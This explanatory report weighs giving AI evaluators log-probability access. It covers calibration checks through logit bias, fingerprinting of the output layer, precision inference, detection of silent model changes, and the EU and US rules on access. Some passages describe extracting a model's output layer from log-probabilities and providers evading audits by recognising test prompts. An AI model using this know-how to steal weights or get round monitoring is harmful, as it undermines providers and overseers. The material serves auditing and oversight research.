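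Companies have the most reason to withhold log-probabilities for hidden reasoning, because the alternatives at each position would reveal much of the text that distillers have tried hardest to obtain. They could still return the top 20 tokens and their log-probabilities for a direct answer, such as the letter a model chooses in a multiple-choice test.

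## What evaluators lose and how access could be arranged

An evaluator who sees only a model's text can still run many tests, but the tests often take more queries or give less certain results. For example, if a model usually refuses a question, finding an answer it rarely gives can take tens of thousands of samples instead of one list of log-probabilities.

Even ordinary test scores are noisier without log-probabilities. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator samples one answer per question, the score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6 points, from sampling alone. With 100 samples per question, it falls to about 0.5 points. An evaluator who can read the 0.70 directly avoids this noise with one query per question. Charnock and colleagues list this reduction in variance as a benefit of deeper access.

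### Checking calibration through yes/no answers

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If it assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can check this by grouping answers by probability and counting the correct ones in each group.

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, showed how to do it without seeing any probabilities, provided the interface offers logit bias. The evaluator asks a true-or-false question, sets the model to write its most likely token, and adds this bias to "true":

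b = −log(t / (1 − t))

The model then writes "true" only if its original probability for "true" was at least t. For a threshold of 0.80, the bias on "true" is −1.39. If the original probability was 0.90, the logit for "true" was 2.20 above the logit for "false". The bias reduces this lead to 0.81, so the model still writes "true". If the original probability was 0.70, the lead was only 0.85, which is smaller than the bias, so the model writes "false".

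Repeating this with many thresholds would reveal the probability, but Plaud and colleagues query each question only once, using different thresholds for different groups of questions, and compare the groups. Suppose that in one group of 1,000 questions, 400 pass a threshold of 0.8, and "true" is correct for 340 of them. In another group of 1,000, 250 pass a threshold of 0.9, and "true" is correct for 230. Subtracting gives about 150 questions per 1,000 with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and "true" is correct for 110 of them, or 73%. A well-calibrated model would be right about 85% of the time in that range, so this one is overconfident.

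The method needs more questions than a direct check. By the paper's error bounds, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many questions with this method and about 32 times as many for an evaluator who can see the probabilities. In simulations, the error fell at about the predicted rates.

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models through a simulated restricted interface. With one query per question, the method measured calibration about as well as Carlini and colleagues' logit-recovery method did with four or five. Plaud's team also used the answers to choose a temperature for recalibrating the models, which gave over 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities.

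However, the method depends on the setting that companies have most reason to remove. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers no longer let users bias logits, and that they return only the score of the token in the reply. The method also works only for questions with two possible answers.

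### Recognizing a model by its output layer

A test result applies to one version of a model. The company may later retrain the model, change its hidden instructions or send some requests to a cheaper model. Mistakes can also change what users get. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

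Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the pattern in a model's outputs as a signature. In the earlier toy model, the logits of tokens A, B, C and D are always a, b, a + b and a − b. The log-probabilities therefore satisfy this equation after every prompt:

log p(C) + log p(D) = 2 × log p(A)

A new hidden prompt changes a and b, but the equation still holds. If retraining changes A's row in the output layer from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the equation fails. After the first toy prompt, the logits of C and D still add up to 2, but twice A's logit is now 2.2. A model the size of gpt-oss-120b would satisfy about 198,000 independent equations of this kind, which is the number of tokens in its vocabulary minus its width, minus one for the unknown constant.

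Finlayson and colleagues read changes in the outputs as follows:

| Log-probabilities for a fixed prompt | Signature | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or a partial update that left the output layer alone |
| Different | Different in only a few independent directions | Possibly a LoRA update, a cheap form of retraining that adds small matrices to the weights |
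| Different | Different | Full retraining |

They only speculate about LoRA and leave the test for it to future work. They tested the basic idea on Pythia-70M, an open-weight model with saved copies from many points in its training. An output from one copy matched that copy's signature but not the signatures of earlier copies, later copies or two related models.

An unchanged signature is weaker evidence than a changed one, because a company could retrain every layer except the last. This might remove the model's safety training, but it would look like a new hidden prompt.

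The method also needs nearly complete lists of log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough of them for a signature would cost about $2,700 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, allowing for OpenAI's inconsistent replies. Each later check would take between 1,000 and 32,000 queries. The same lists would let an outsider recover the output layer up to an unknown matrix, so a company can't offer this check to the public without also allowing the extraction attack. The top 20 log-probabilities are too few for either the check or the attack.

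### Numerical precision from one short list

Twenty log-probabilities are enough to reveal the numerical format of a model's logits. This matters to evaluators because a company could test a model in one format and serve it in a cheaper one with fewer bits per number, which can make its answers worse.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, inferred a model's precision using the fact that a low-precision format can represent only certain values. For example, a model with a three-token vocabulary and a format that allows only multiples of 0.25 might produce logits of 3.00, 2.25 and 1.50. The softmax subtracts 3.53 from each, which gives log-probabilities of −0.53, −1.28 and −2.03. These are no longer multiples of 0.25, but adding 3.53 to each restores them. An outsider who doesn't know the 3.53 can search for a number that turns all the log-probabilities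 into multiples. Three values might fit a coarse format by chance, but 20 are very unlikely to.

The method reliably told apart 32-bit, 8-bit and two kinds of 16-bit logits from a single request. It indicated that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 use 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format called BF16. This is only partial evidence of how a company runs a model, because the company could store the weights in fewer bits than the logits.

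The finding also shows that companies are leaking a small amount of information. It came from a short list of log-probabilities that users could not influence, which is the kind of access that resists the extraction attack. A company could hide the format by adding a little noise to the log-probabilities.

### Silent changes

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheaper check that detects many kinds of change but can't identify their cause. The researchers send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the list of log-probabilities. They repeat this because the values fluctuate slightly, partly according to which other requests the computer is processing. They then average each token's log-probability over an earlier and a later period and calculate

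S = average over all tokens of |earlier average − later average|

If two tokens' averages move from −0.32 and −1.32 to −0.37 and −1.22, S, the average size of the changes, is (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075. To find out whether that is unusually high, the researchers mix the lists from both periods, split them at random many times and recalculate S each time. If random splits rarely give a value that high, the model has probably changed.

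In tests on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of further training. The table compares it with three text-only methods, including a later one from Chauvin and colleagues. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it reads | ROC-AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking log-probabilities | Log-probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
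| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing sets of written replies | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last result comes from a larger set of models, so the comparison with the other rows is only rough.

A border input is a prompt for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token. At a temperature of 0, a model almost always gives the same first token to the same prompt, but on a border input tiny numerical differences decide between the two. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that one token appears every time. An unchanged model would still give the same token in three tries about a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. If five prompts each give the same token in all three tries, the chance of a false alarm is about one in 1,000.

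Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. Their search failed on two endpoints running OpenAI's gpt-oss models because the interface hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. The method would also be hard to use on GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons and doesn't let developers set the temperature. Text is therefore a good substitute for log-probabilities on simpler models, but a worse one on the strongest.

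Both methods found changes in real services. The researchers tracking log-probabilities monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change; two of those contacted declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

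A provider could evade such monitoring by recognizing the test prompts and returning stored answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that avoids easily recognized patterns and needs no logits. It compares the service with an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, so to test a closed model, the auditor would first have to obtain a copy.

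To check that the public service runs the model they tested, an evaluator has to make the same measurement on both. Monitoring the public service alone doesn't show this. If a company returns log-probabilities only through a special account, the evaluator can't repeat the measurement from an ordinary one, and has to trust that both accounts reach the same model. Border inputs, where the model's top tokens are tied, could help, but the public version may have different hidden instructions, which could break the ties even if the model is the same.

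### Four ways to arrange access

A company could make log-probabilities available in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who must trust whom | What could leak | Tests that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public top-k list | The company must trust its defences against every customer | Numerical precision, material for distillation, and whatever later attacks can extract | Ranking options beneath a refusal, calibration checks and change detection, by anyone |
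| Log-probabilities for vetted evaluators | The company must trust the evaluators, and the public must trust both | The same information if an evaluator loses or misuses it, plus the output layer if the lists are complete | The same tests, and scoring of answers the model didn't write if the company allows it |
| An evaluator working inside the company | The company must trust the evaluator with its secrets, and the public must trust the evaluator's independence | What the evaluator remembers or copies | Potentially all tests, including those on activations and weights |
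| A service that returns only a test score | The evaluator must trust whoever runs the service | The test questions, and a few bits of information per score | Tests that the evaluator can specify in advance |

Under every arrangement, someone has to trust that the log-probabilities come from the right model. Public access reduces the need for trust most, because many people can compare their results and the company can't easily tell which of them are evaluators.

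For vetted evaluators, Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of what each evaluator did and non-disclosure agreements. These safeguards take staff time to set up, and evaluators often have little time to use the access they get. Two outside groups, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

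An evaluator inside the company could work in a supervised room on the company's own equipment. This would make it harder to copy large amounts of data, but the evaluator could still remember a number such as the model's width. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another.

The score-only service would reveal the least about the model. The evaluator would submit questions and an answer key, and the service would report in how many refusals the model still gave the correct option the highest probability, such as 70 of 100. A count out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information. Recovering the whole output layer of gpt-oss-120b from such scores would take about 350 million tests, even if each weight were recovered to only 4 bits.

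Requiring every test to include at least 100 questions wouldn't fully protect individual probabilities. An evaluator could submit 99 questions with known results and one new question, then subtract the known results from the total to get the new result. Limiting the number of tests would still keep the leak small.

Evaluators would need to check that the service reports accurate scores. They could resubmit the questions with a wrong option marked as correct in each. If the model ranked the right option first on 70 of 100 questions and split the other 30 evenly among the three wrong options, the score should fall from 70 to about 10. This check would catch mistakes but not a company determined to cheat.

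Cryptography could eventually reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output came from a particular model without revealing its weights. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* cites a method that takes several minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

### What rules and proposals say about access

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the clearest text on how much access evaluators should get. It applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must get adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)" and chains of thought. Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent external evaluators.

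The appendix names logits but not log-probabilities. The phrase "other forms of raw model outputs" probably covers log-probabilities, which anyone with the full list of logits can calculate. The code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, which strengthens the wording, but it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which weakens it. An evaluator who wants logits should therefore be ready to explain which test needs them. Companies must also consider the security risks of deeper access.

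A company must have its model evaluated externally unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators must have suitable security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. In return, the company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

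Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to three standards in the code's definition of "appropriate": black-box access to "best practice", grey-box access to "the state of the art" and white-box access to "more innovative" processes. Log-probabilities fall under grey-box access, which they think might suit releases with large jumps in capability. On this reading, a company releasing a minor update could give evaluators only text.

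Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, as its *Article 92* page explains. A regulation on how this works took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft listed APIs, internal access, source code and model weights among the possible forms of access, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports. An expert with the weights could compute log-probabilities even if the Commission's request didn't mention them.

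Before these rules existed, Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They said that testing a model only through its replies could miss serious problems, such as hidden triggers for bad behaviour, and proposed technical, legal and physical safeguards to limit leaks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists chains of thought, logits and samples of internal logs as examples of grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify chains of thought as black-box. A contract that promised only "grey-box access" could therefore give an evaluator chains of thought but no log-probabilities. The contract could avoid this ambiguity by naming log-probabilities and stating how many the evaluator will receive per token.

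Two recent US proposals would put evaluators inside AI companies. One is the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The other is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would use government evaluators, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither appears to mention log-probabilities. An evaluator inside a company could still see only text, so such a law would also need to specify what evaluators may measure.

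### Public access, vetted access or none

The main argument for public access is that outsiders don't need the company's permission. They can test a model repeatedly, publish what they find and notice changes the company hasn't announced. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the known harms, and would keep the features that make their method possible.

That conclusion is most convincing for open-weight models, because their weights are already public. Monitoring also found most of the suspected changes in these models. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* recommends that providers return log-probabilities, especially for open-weight models and for models behind the frontier, where theft is less of a concern. For a company's strongest model, a public top-k list would also help distillers, so the balance is less clear.

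Vetted access allows stronger tests than a company could safely offer everyone. An evaluator could get log-probabilities for answers that the model never wrote, as OpenAI's echo setting once allowed. The company would know who had the data and could hold them to a contract. But it may choose evaluators who are unlikely to criticize it, or end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome result. Rules like the EU code reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to be independent, but companies still appoint them.

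A company can argue for withholding log-probabilities from everyone. Text-only methods now detect many unannounced changes to a model at little cost, and log-probabilities are less informative after the model has reasoned. Researchers also keep finding new information in old data, as Zhang and colleagues did with numerical precision, so a company that shares log-probabilities can't know what it is revealing.

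These points support caution toward the public more than toward evaluators. Some evaluations require a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could misuse such a model to get help with a cyberattack. A company that trusts an evaluator with that model has little reason to withhold a list of 20 log-probabilities.

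### Do evaluators with deeper access still need log-probabilities?

Evaluators who can retrain a model or read its activations have stronger tools than log-probabilities. Retraining can recover facts that log-probabilities don't reveal, and the activation-based classifier in *Inside-Out* ranked answers better than any score based on token probabilities. If every evaluator had the weights, it would hardly matter whether providers shared log-probabilities.

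But most evaluators don't have such access. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box tests. For those evaluators, log-probabilities would be a real improvement, and a company could provide them without building a system for retraining or reading activations.

Log-probabilities also remain useful alongside retraining. Retraining changes the model and, as Feng and colleagues showed, can teach it the answers that the evaluator is trying to uncover. Reading log-probabilities doesn't change the model, so an evaluator could record how the original ranks the answers, then retrain a copy and compare the two. If the original already ranked the right answers well above the guessing baseline while refusing to give them, the retraining can't be what taught the model those answers.

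Comparing the probabilities of four option letters takes less preparation than reading activations, because the evaluator doesn't have to train a classifier. An evaluator with only a few days could start with the probabilities and save the slower tests for unclear cases.

Activation access is also riskier for the company. Someone who sees the final internal vectors as well as the logits can solve for the output layer's weights exactly, not just up to an unknown matrix. In the toy model, A's logit is 1 when the vector is (1, 2) and 2 when it is (2, 1), so A's weights must be (1, 0). If a company already trusts an evaluator with activations, withholding log-probabilities from that evaluator adds very little protection.
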